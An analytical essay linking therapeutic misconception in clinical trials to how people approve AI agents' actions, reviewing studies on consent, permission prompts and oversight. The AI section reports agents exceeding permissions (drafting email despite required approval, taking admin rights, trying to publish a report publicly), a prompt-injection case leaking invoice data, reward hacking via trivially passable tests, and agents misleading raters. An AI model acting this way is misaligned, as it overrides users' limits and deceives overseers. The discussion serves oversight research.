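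Kim's objection to the purpose question also applies to doctors. An oncologist asked what trials are for might instead say why she offers them to her patients. But the same survey also asked doctors why they enroll patients, and between 50% and 60% of each group cited access to state-of-the-art treatment. Many more doctors gave this as their reason for enrolling patients than as the purpose of trials, so a good number of them evidently saw the difference. This makes it harder to argue that the rest misunderstood the purpose question.

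The 46% is weaker evidence, because expecting a benefit is not the same as confusing research with care, and some of those researchers may have had good grounds for their hopes. Still, the figure is striking because consent forms in the same field so rarely included a definite statement about the chance of benefit. A participant might read that benefit was impossible to predict, and then discuss the trial with someone who expected it.

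Conversations of this kind may well influence patients. *I didn't really understand it, I just thought it'd help* reports on people with advanced lung cancer in a trial without a placebo. Some thought doctors had assigned treatment after assessing them, and most gave little thought to the trial's unknown risks because they felt something was better than nothing. Comments by clinical staff appear to have encouraged their belief in the treatment in some cases. An investigator who shares the misconception can't easily correct it, which is one reason to have somebody else explain the trial.

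### Optimism, desperation and publicity

A participant might understand the trial and accept that most people in it will get no benefit, yet still be sure that she will. Jansen and colleagues' idea of unrealistic optimism covers this case, which neither frames nor bad consent forms would explain. If unrealistic optimism is the cause, explaining how trials work may not help much, because she already knows.

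Some evidence for this explanation comes from people with depression, who might be expected to have less of this bias. In a study of treatment-resistant depression described by Thong and colleagues, people with more severe depression showed fewer signs of the misconception, perhaps because their low mood made them more realistic.

But severe depression can also make people more hopeful about an experimental treatment. *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* (Poppe, Lyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people with more severe depression had more favourable expectations of therapy with ketamine or psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. The two findings are compatible, since desperation could raise a person's hopes for a drug without changing their beliefs about the trial.

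Poppe and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Berlin who were interested in one of two trials of psychedelics for treatment-resistant depression. Twelve had been ill for more than ten years, and many saw the trial as a last resort. Some expected a cure. Others said they expected only small changes, and seemed to be keeping their hopes down to avoid another disappointment. Some liked the drugs because they thought of them as natural, though the trials used synthetic versions.

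Two of the 17 gave a second interview after taking part in a trial. One had insisted beforehand that they had no strong expectations, but later realised this was untrue. Kim and Weinfurt worry that a patient who states high odds may only be expressing hope. This participant had instead understated a strong hope. If that is common, careful interviews could miss unrealistic expectations as well as overcount them, but one participant is very weak evidence.

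Poppe and colleagues think that enthusiastic media coverage often feeds unrealistic expectations of psychedelics. This is plausible, and Thong and colleagues mention earlier work in which media reports led people to seek research in the hope of better treatment. However, the Berlin interviews did not measure the effect of publicity. Seven of the 17 had taken psychedelics before, so some of their optimism came from experience. Both trials also had an extension in which participants from any group could get the drug, so those who expected to receive it eventually were not mistaken.

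### Where a trial supplies the care people lack

In poor places, people may have better reasons to treat a trial as a source of care. In *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?*, Paré Toe, Ravinetto and colleagues (2013) studied a trial at a health centre in Bobo-Dioulasso, Burkina Faso, that compared the country's two standard malaria treatments in children. A visit and a course of drugs for a child normally cost about 90 US cents, and almost half of the local population lived on less than a dollar a day.

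The researchers surveyed parents and guardians when they arrived at the health centre and again as they left. Of the 162 whose children joined the trial, 114 (70.4%) had come looking for the research team and already decided to take part. They had mostly heard about the team from neighbours, as one that gave free care, worked on malaria or helped children. In a later survey of 112 households, only one person recalled first hearing of the research as a trial of medicines.

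The consent process does not seem to have changed this. As they left, 97.5% of the parents of recruited children could name a benefit of the trial, 4.9% knew the reasons for it, and 2.6% could name a risk.

The 4.9% figure does not imply a misconception rate of 95%, because someone who can't say why researchers are doing a study may have no belief about its purpose. The parents' main belief, that the trial would give their children free and decent treatment, was also true. Both drugs were already standard, so expecting benefit was reasonable. The study does show that a perfect explanation at the consent stage would have come too late for most of these families. The research team had informed the community before recruitment began, but people mainly told each other that the care was free.

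The Cambodian clinic was in a similar position. It stood in the grounds of the district health centre, had its own staff and laboratory, and treated only people in its trials. Of the 40 people interviewed in 2025, 19 had taken part in one of these trials. Interviewees compared the clinic favourably with the health centre, with its queues and appointment tickets, and some described the trials as routine treatment. Others understood the trials well, including one participant who explained that the researchers wanted to know whether a longer or shorter course of medicine worked better. The interviewers worked for the research unit and met people at its clinic. This may have encouraged praise, but it is less clear why it would lead people to mistake a trial for treatment.

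Language can add to the confusion. *Rapid Ethical Appraisal* (Gebresilase, Deresse and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from two rural areas of Ethiopia in early 2014, before a genetic study of podoconiosis, a disabling swelling of the legs. Most patients and healthy community members thought research was routine health care. The Amharic word for research sounds much like a word that can mean a medical diagnosis or a police investigation. People also associated giving blood with HIV tests, because they rarely gave it for any other reason.

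The planned study only asked people for saliva. It was not a trial and offered no drug, so people can expect treatment from research even when it includes nothing resembling one. This fits the theory of frames better than it fits desperation or optimism, since the interviewees were describing research in general and had no particular outcome to hope for. Many of them had no concept of research at all, which is a more basic problem than a clash of frames.

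### A neutral educator

Researchers first tried to correct the belief as part of the psychiatric project of the 1980s. Some patients heard about their study from a neutral educator as well as from the investigators, who had an interest in recruiting them. Thong and colleagues report the results from the 1987 paper.

| What participants understood | With an educator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment would be random | 50% | 25% |
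| The study would use a placebo | 100% | 73% |
| The study would be double-blind | 56% | 31% |
| The protocol would limit their treatment | 29% | 2% |

The educator improved every item by 25 to 27 percentage points, a large effect for a conversation. But the items started from very different levels, and the lowest was recognising that the protocol would restrict treatment, the item closest to the misconception. Even with an educator, 71% of patients did not recognise this, and half did not know that assignment was random.

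These are also questions about facts, and Appelbaum and colleagues found that people could know the facts without applying them to themselves. Some patients the educator taught about randomisation may therefore have kept the mistaken belief.

The whole project covered only 88 people, so the percentages come from small groups. Thong and colleagues cite a second paper with a similar result, but it comes from the same team and draws on 88 consent sessions, apparently the same ones, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

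### Explaining why trials are built as they are

Lidz and Appelbaum proposed in 2002 that investigators should describe how research differs from treatment, and added that someone needed to test whether this worked. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* reported such a test 15 years later and stated that no earlier study had looked for ways to reduce the misconception. Appelbaum, who worked on that test, had also worked on an earlier experiment that taught patients about randomisation and placebos, so the statement is fair only if that experiment doesn't count.

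The researchers recruited patients with heart disease, cancer, depression, diabetes or high blood pressure, mostly from clinics in Massachusetts. They showed each person a narrated slideshow about a hypothetical trial for their condition, modelled on a real trial. Half of the patients, chosen at random, first watched a separate 12-minute slideshow that the researchers call "scientific reframing". It explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, and that they can't influence who gets which. It also gave the reasons for blinding and for limits on doses and other medicines. Finally, it said that all of these features exist to make the results valid, not to improve participants' care.

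The slideshow's design follows directly from the theory of frames. Patients who read an ordinary consent form learn that a computer will assign their treatment, but have to work out why for themselves. The slideshow gave patients the reason before they could supply a medical one, and before any details of the particular trial, so that they might interpret those details correctly from the start.

Of the 158 people who agreed to take part, 154 completed the study. The ten-item misconception scale runs from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning more misconception. The reframing group averaged 24.9 and the control group 30.9, a difference of six points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). Correcting two or three wrong answers would lower a person's score by roughly that much.

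The true effect may be somewhat smaller. By chance, 43% of the reframing group had a college degree, compared with 31% of the controls, and people with more education tend to score lower anyway. The difference in scores remained significant after the researchers controlled for education. The paper's abstract gives the reframing group's score as 26.4, which would shrink the gap to 4.5 points. This may be the adjusted figure, though the paper doesn't say so. The researchers had designed the study around a five-point difference, which they considered meaningful.

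A bigger doubt is whether the scale measured appreciation or only memory. People completed it immediately after the slideshows, and its items covered the same points that the reframing slideshow explained. Someone who has just heard that a trial's methods are not meant to improve her care can reject a statement that they are, without having changed her mind about what would happen to her. The woman in the borderline personality trial could also have repeated what she had heard. To find out whether reframing improves appreciation as well as memory, researchers would need to ask people about their own treatment some weeks later.

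Even so, this is the best evidence that explanation can reduce the misconception. It also supports the theory of frames, though not conclusively, because the reframing group got 12 extra minutes of teaching as well as a new frame. A control group that spent the same 12 minutes on a longer account of the particular trial would have separated the effect of the new frame from that of the extra teaching.

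### The effect on willingness to join

Many trials struggle to recruit, and investigators worry that if people join because they think the trial is treatment, correcting them could make recruitment worse. The 2017 study asked all participants whether they would join the hypothetical trial if they had to decide right then. In the reframing group, 52.4% said yes, compared with 56.3% of the controls, a difference that was not statistically significant. Psychiatric News reports that Appelbaum, in his 2021 lecture, called the fears about recruitment unwarranted based on this result.

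That is more than 154 people can establish. The reported percentages differ by 3.9 points, and the uncertainty follows from the sizes of the two groups:

- Standard error: √(0.524 × 0.476 ÷ 74 + 0.563 × 0.437 ÷ 80) = 0.080, or 8.0 points
- Margin of error: 1.96 × 8.0 = 15.7 points
- 95% confidence interval: −3.9 ± 15.7, or from −19.6 to +11.8 points

So the results are compatible with a fall of about 20 percentage points or a rise of about 12, or anything in between. (The paper also gives the number of willing people in the reframing group as 38 of 74, or 51.4%, which would move the whole interval down by one point.) With a 20-point fall, a trial that would have recruited 56 of every 100 people invited would recruit about 36, a loss of more than a third, and few investigators would then call the fear of losing participants unwarranted. With a 12-point rise, reframing would help recruitment.

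The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the study to detect a difference in willingness. To reduce the margin to five points, they would have needed about 760 people per group, ten times as many as they had.

They also cite a review of other audio-visual consent aids, which found that the aids did not harm recruitment but hardly improved understanding. If people learned almost nothing new from the aids, the recruitment figures can't show what happens when people learn the truth.

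The result is even harder to apply to real trials because the trials in the study were hypothetical. Agreeing to join committed people to nothing, and the researchers excluded anyone whose clinician expected them to be invited to a real trial. None of the hypothetical trials had a placebo group, so what people learned about the design was fairly easy to accept. A person with depression who learns that she may spend weeks taking an inactive pill has a much stronger reason to change her mind.

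### Whether the belief drives the decision

In the 2017 study, people who were willing to join averaged 27.9 on the misconception scale, and those who were unwilling averaged 27.8. If people enrolled mainly because they mistook research for care, the willing group should have scored higher. This comparison is also uncertain, by about four points in either direction, but it shows no sign of a difference. Among the adolescents considering the HIV prevention trial, choosing to join was not significantly correlated with expecting an assignment that suited their needs. People who declined Kim's sham surgery trials had expected almost as much benefit as those who enrolled.

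These results come from small samples and mostly from imaginary trials, but they all point the same way. For most people, the belief is probably not the main reason for joining. People who understand a trial may still join to get a new drug, closer monitoring or a specialist's opinion, or to help others. The parents in Burkina Faso wanted free treatment for their children, and they could still have expected it after an accurate explanation of the trial.

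But an average can hide people whose decision depended on the belief. Reframing could put off some people who wanted personal care and reassure others who had suspected that researchers choose treatments for their own convenience, with little change in the totals. Each person in the 2017 study answered only once, so the results don't show whether this happened. Researchers could find out by asking people before and after the explanation, and by asking those who changed their minds why.

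Trials also need to keep the participants they recruit. Thong and colleagues point out that participants may drop out if they discover halfway through that nobody is tailoring their care. If researchers explained a trial properly, they might recruit somewhat fewer people but keep more of them, which could be a worthwhile tradeoff in a long trial. The 2017 paper recommends that future studies track both recruitment and retention in real trials.

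How much this matters for consent depends on which account of consent is right. For Millum and Bromwich, it matters whether the truth could have changed a participant's mind. If the belief seldom drives the decision, that would be true of relatively few participants, though an investigator can't easily tell which ones. Appelbaum's waiver argument applies regardless, even to someone who would gladly have given up personal care if told that the trial required it.

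## What people understand when they approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent combines a language model with software tools that let it take actions, such as searching an inbox, booking a ride, editing files or running programs on someone's computer. Many people who use agents for everyday errands are lay principals, meaning non-experts for whom an AI system acts and whose approval it seeks. Like trial participants, they must approve or refuse procedures they may not fully understand.

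### How an agent asks for approval

An agent can show its plan and wait for approval. It can also stop for permission at individual steps, such as deleting a file or paying for something. Or the user can give standing permission for all actions of a certain kind.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to another AI model that users could barely see or control. With its "Needs approval" setting on, for example, the Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely.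 These products change quickly, but the examples show that people can misunderstand a permission setting before they see any request.

People can also go wrong with the request itself. The simplest failure is not to read it.

People can also misjudge the consequences of an action they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A person approving that step could know exactly what it was for without seeing how much power it gave.

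The remaining failure is to misread the purpose of the action. Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her to the airport, and it requests access to her recent bank transactions. She assumes it needs them to pay for the ride, but it is compiling a travel budget she never asked for. Of these failures, hers is the closest to therapeutic misconception, while misjudging the consequences is more like misestimation.

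The comparison with trials is imperfect. Trial participants are often wrong to assume that a procedure is meant to benefit them, but users can reasonably assume this about an agent's steps, because most of those steps do serve the user's task.

### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether ordinary people can tell a good plan from a bad one. In the study, 248 people completed six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

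The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with flawed ones. The table shows how many people in the two groups that could not edit the plans trusted each one, and how often the agent got the task right when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
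| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Changing alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Return flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust was almost no help in telling whether a plan was sound. He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked plausible because they were all clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

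Some of this trust had a reasonable basis. The credit card plan had flaws but usually worked, so people who expected a correct outcome were mostly right. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. To spot this flaw, participants had to remember from the tutorial that each step could contain only one action. People who missed the flaw lacked this technical knowledge and were not necessarily careless.

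Letting people edit plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes raised the success rate in the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but also damaged plans that had been fine. In the alarm task, the success rate was 75% to 82% among people who could edit the plan and 89% to 95% among those who could not.

Approving individual steps helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from about 5% to a little over 20%, but more than three-quarters of the people who checked every step still ended up with a wrong result.

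The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so these success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding about trust may apply better to current agents, since newer models also write fluent plans. But participants weren't risking their own money or holidays, and they earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result. They might have checked a real currency exchange more carefully.

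The study measured how well people predicted consequences. Participants knew the goal of each task because the researchers had assigned it, but the study did not test whether they understood what each step was for.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reported that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time.

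Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reviewing each command. This may be true, but we would also expect a high rate from careful users of an agent that seldom asks for anything dangerous. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use an automated reviewer in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a user for approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of them. If its decisions were right, a perfectly attentive person would also have approved 99% of these requests.

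The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret. A user may reject a plan because she read it closely and found a mistake, or because it made her realise she wanted something else.

A better test is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

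The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People do not lose their expertise over 50 prompts, so the fall probably reflects fatigue or habit. But fatigue cannot explain why about 83% approved the command early on. They may not have read it, or may have read it without recognising the danger. Trębacz and colleagues list both lack of expertise and fatigue as reasons people approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, but give no figures to separate the two.

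Anthropic published this experiment to support its decision to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and may have cared less about damage there than on their own machines. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Lay people would probably find a dangerous command even harder to recognise.

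### What changes with experience

People grant an agent more freedom as they get used to it. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder on a study by Anthropic, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki puts the share above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. According to that summary, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners.

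These users may have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible way to supervise. But people who use an agent hundreds of times may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

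People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share who read requests carefully is probably lower. They also tend to overstate how much they understand. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agent was doing, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted its reports of what it was doing. In the interviews, where people had to describe their understanding, almost half said they understood only partly or not at all.

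People may also misjudge how much they have allowed when they grant broad standing permissions. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent to allowing any command. Some users surely knew this and accepted the risk, but others may have thought the permission was narrow.

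### Lay people supervising an assistant

Programmers are a poor guide to how other users behave. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant followed a fixed script and attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond what the user had requested.

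One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on the ten actions that an automated reviewer passed to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could allow it, have the assistant ask, or never allow it.

Participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unrequested ones. Of these participants, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, about a third let the assistant read their private messages, and 21% let it announce their trip publicly. They took only about eight seconds per decision, but their approval rates would not have differed this much if they had clicked without reading. The plain language of the prompts probably helped, and 18 requests are too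 few to cause much fatigue.

People who had set rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, a larger share than the other groups did. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Yan cannot say why they were more permissive. The comparison is also uneven, because their rules had already settled some cases and the later recruits all went into this group. But the rules group still blocked less than the others when Yan excluded those later recruits. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

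Approving an unrequested action can be reasonable, since someone may be glad of $12 travel insurance that she hadn't thought to ask for. She misreads the purpose only if she doesn't realise that the insurance goes beyond her request, and Yan did not ask about this.

The requests, however, were worded differently from the questions participants had answered before the simulated day. Those questions covered similar actions, gave the assistant's reason and made clear that nobody had requested the action. One described an assistant that reads private messages "to fill in some details for you", although the user had not asked it to touch them. During the day, the description was only "Read your private messages", and no label marked the action as unrequested. In the rules group, people who had answered "never" beforehand later received a request for the matching action in 56 cases, and they approved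 it in 24. Perhaps they had changed their minds, or perhaps they no longer noticed that the action had nothing to do with their task, but only asking them why could have shown which.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presented people with hypothetical requests to find out what influences their choices, with the aim of automating those choices. If people approve a request because they misread its purpose, a system that learns from their approvals could repeat the mistake without asking them again.

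### Whether explanations help

The evidence that He and colleagues review is mixed on whether it helps to have the agent explain itself. In some experiments, explanations made people less likely to rely on an AI system when it was wrong, but the benefit was inconsistent across settings. Other work found an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who see an explanation think they understand a system better than they do. In a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, convincing explanations from language models led people to rely too much on the models when they were wrong.

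This research mostly concerns advice, such as whether a claim is true, rather than permission to act. Yan gave all three groups the same descriptions of the actions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have refused more actions if they had been given a fuller explanation. Yan proposes varying the wording in future studies and asking people for their reasons.

The reframing slideshow reduced therapeutic misconception, but the researchers who made it understood the imaginary trial's design and had nothing to gain if patients joined. An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably also explain its next step incorrectly, just as an investigator who shares the misconception may explain a trial incorrectly. A separate reviewer that compares the action with the user's original request might do better, for the same reason that a neutral educator helped in the psychiatric trials.

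More detail can also be a burden. One participant in He and colleagues' study complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed" and doubted that people needed to see everything as long as the job got done. People who took part in planning and execution reported a heavier mental load and were less confident, but their trust matched the quality of the plans no better.

### Chatbots that people take for therapists

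Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, have already applied the term "therapeutic misconception" to users of AI mental health chatbots who underestimate a chatbot's limits and overestimate its ability to provide therapy. They think misleading marketing, a feeling of having a relationship with the chatbot, biased design and reduced autonomy can contribute to the misconception.

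The main example is Jane, an invented patient with depression and anxiety who loses her job and can no longer easily afford weekly therapy. Her therapist suggests a chatbot for $10 a month. It will track her mood, offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and alert the therapist if she gets worse. Jane and the therapist will meet only when needed. Jane improves at first. When she later becomes suicidal, the chatbot offers more exercises and helpline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot could not give her the care she needed.

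Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon say that Jane mistook a supporting tool for a replacement. But the chatbot did replace most of her regular sessions and deliver a form of therapy. She mainly misjudged how well it would work in a crisis, which is closer to misestimation than to misconception.

They come closer to the original idea when they mention that a chatbot may serve purposes unrelated to Jane's needs, such as letting a therapist take on more patients and earn more. If Jane wrongly believed that her therapist had recommended it only for her sake, she would be making much the same mistake as a trial participant with therapeutic misconception.

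The companies' descriptions make such mistakes easy. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon found that the website of one chatbot, Woebot, warned that the chatbot should "not replace clinical care" but also offered "easy-to-use therapeutic solutions". *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023) adds that the site advertised having no appointments or waiting rooms, which invites comparison with visiting a therapist rather than reading a self-help book. Many consent forms for gene transfer trials were similarly inconsistent.

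Many people now discuss their troubles with general-purpose chatbots instead. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025) notes that companies design AI assistants to provide information and solutions, and AI companions to act as friends. It warns against presenting a chatbot character as a therapist, licensed or not. Someone who knows this and still finds a chatbot helpful to talk to has no misconception. To learn how many users do have one, researchers would need to survey what users think these products are for, because neither Jane's story nor a comparison of replies can show that.

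### The question about purpose

People who approved an agent's actions in the studies described here were never asked what they thought those actions were for. The studies provide more evidence about whether people read requests and foresee the consequences.

| Evidence | Not reading the request | Misjudging the consequences | Misreading the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' plans | Not measured separately | Measured through trust in the outcome | Not measured |
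| Anthropic's planted command | Measured, but mixed with misjudged danger | Measured, but mixed with inattention | Not measured |
| Salerno and colleagues' survey | Self-reported | Only self-rated understanding of the agent | Only whether people say they consider it |
| Yan's simulated day | Inferred from the pattern of approvals | Not tested | Approval of unrequested actions, without reasons |

The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study seem to consider purpose. Two-thirds said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and one interviewee said they would probably decline anything that seemed "very unrelated". But people can judge this only if they know what the action contributes to the task. Another interviewee approved an action expecting one thing and saw the agent do something else.

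An action can also serve more than one purpose. A person who lets an agent read a file may be right that this helps with her task but not know whether the agent's provider will also use the contents to train its models. One of the practitioners considered this possibility before sharing code. Only one of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed addressed the concern that private data might reach the agent's provider.

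Researchers could adapt the two-question method from cancer trials to find out what approvers think an action is for. To judge the answers, they would also need to know the action's actual purpose. A trial's protocol states its purpose, but an agent chooses many of its steps as it goes along, and its own explanation of a step may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a scripted assistant like Yan's, because they decide in advance what each action is for.

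## What approval is worth when the purpose is misread

Misreading the purpose of an agent's action could matter well beyond a single task, because some ideas for making AI safe depend on people's approval.

### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), defines an AI as intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. An AI can meet this definition even if it fails. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. He is still aligned with her because he is trying to get her what she wants.

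This definition doesn't mention approval. An agent could try to do what a person wants without ever asking her, or ask constantly while pursuing something else. But developers can't easily look inside an agent to see what it is trying to do, so they rely heavily on whether people approve of its behaviour. The agent also needs to learn what the person wants, and her approval is an obvious source of evidence.

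In 2014 Christiano had proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead looks for the action that best achieves its goal. Christiano thought an approval-directed agent would fail more gracefully. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from the people who might fix it, but an agent whose overseer rates its actions carelessly would do careless work. The disadvantage is that an approval-directed agent acts only on ideas that look good to the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves she thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

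In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano asks what the operator would think of an action "upon reflection", after considering it at length. A quick click on a permission prompt is at best a rough guide to that judgment. Careless clicks therefore don't refute his proposal, but they are a problem for anyone who treats them as a record of what people want.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of using approval to train AI systems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that bring it the most reward over time, and it may find high-scoring strategies that its designers would reject if they understood them. Under MONA, the system learns to maximise only the reward for its next step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. It therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that earns reward several steps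 later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

However, MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about a single step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the system can still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

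### What a signature shows

Evidence from trials suggests that people can sign a consent form and describe the procedure correctly without knowing what the procedure is for. In the Burkina Faso malaria trial, Paré Toe and colleagues found that only 41 of 162 parents and guardians remembered that the children did not all get the same medicine. In interviews, even people who remembered the two treatments thought that each child's constitution or health problems determined which one the child got.

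A person approving an agent's action can make the same kind of mistake. She may correctly name the file the agent wants to send and the company that will receive it, but be wrong about why the agent is sending it. Her approval and her accurate description of the action don't show whether she understands its purpose.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a permission request that doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal. She could repeat the request word for word without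 realising that sending the file would break her instruction to share only the totals.

### How far the comparison with trials holds

A trial's protocol states its purpose, so researchers can check a participant's belief against it. An AI's action may have no such document, and even the AI's developer may not know the action's purpose. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Seth Herd writes that developers train current models towards roughly four objectives: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. Herd thinks it is hard to predict how this mixture will develop in more capable systems that can remember and reason about their goals.

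This strengthens the worry, because nobody can correct a user's belief about a purpose that nobody knows. But it also makes the mistake harder to define. Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how words like "intention" apply to an AI, and if there is no fact about what an agent is trying to do, a user can't be wrong about it. For everyday errands, a simpler test is whether the step contributes to the task in the way the user thinks it does.

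An agent may also write its own explanation. Investigators write consent forms too, but an ethics committee reads them before any participant does, whereas an agent can write its explanation moments before the user reads it. Farquhar and colleagues would allow an agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make the agent more likely to earn approval for things the overseer wouldn't want. If developers train agents on approvals, the training will favour explanations that persuade people, which may not be the most accurate ones. This seems the most serious difference from trials, though developers can partly avoid it by basing descriptions of actions on an independent record.

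The worry is weaker when someone gives approval repeatedly. A trial participant usually signs once, although she can withdraw later. Someone who uses an agent every day can see what her approvals lead to and change her instructions. If she thinks the agent is booking refundable tickets and it isn't, she will probably find out and correct it. But feedback only helps with mistakes she notices, and it may come too late.

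Finally, an ethics committee reviews a trial before anyone joins, which gives some protection to participants who misunderstand it. Often nobody has reviewed an agent's action before the user sees it, though this is changing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated check of agents' actions would become the default in most Claude apps, not just its coding agent. The check considers whether an action fits what the user asked for as well as whether it is dangerous. In one case inside the company, it blocked an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

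Anthropic also examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The company didn't assign users to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a reviewer can protect people who don't understand what they approve. Unlike an ethics committee, the automated check comes from the company that sells the agent.

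### A shop owner approves a transfer

Suppose Nadia, who owns a small shop, asks an agent to win back customers who haven't bought anything for a year. The agent drafts a discount offer, then asks permission to send her customer records to a marketing company. The request correctly names the file and the company. Nadia approves, thinking the company will email the offer, but the agent is sending the records so the company can combine them with data from other shops and work out which customers are worth pursuing.

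Nadia has misread the purpose, like Mark, who thought a toxicity study was an attempt to shrink his tumour. Heynemann and colleagues report that Horng and Grady regard this kind of mistake as a categorical error rather than one of degree. If she knew about the profiling but thought the chance of a data leak was one in a thousand when it was one in twenty, she would have misjudged the odds, like Susan. If she knew the purpose and the odds and hoped her customers would come back, she would be an optimist, like Thomas, and not mistaken.

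The positions on trials lead to different views of Nadia's approval. Appelbaum would probably say she hasn't authorised the transfer in the sense that matters. In his account, a patient can't release a doctor from the duty of personal care without knowing it. Nadia expected the agent to stick to her errand, and she didn't knowingly release it from that limit. Software probably can't owe anyone loyalty, but the company that provides it can have obligations to its customers.

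Kim's group would first want to know what Nadia believes. If a researcher asked her what the transfer was for and she said "to get my customers back", she might be describing her own aim while knowing what the marketing company does. The researcher would have to ask how she understood the question. The example assumes that Nadia is mistaken, but another shop owner could give the same answer without being mistaken.

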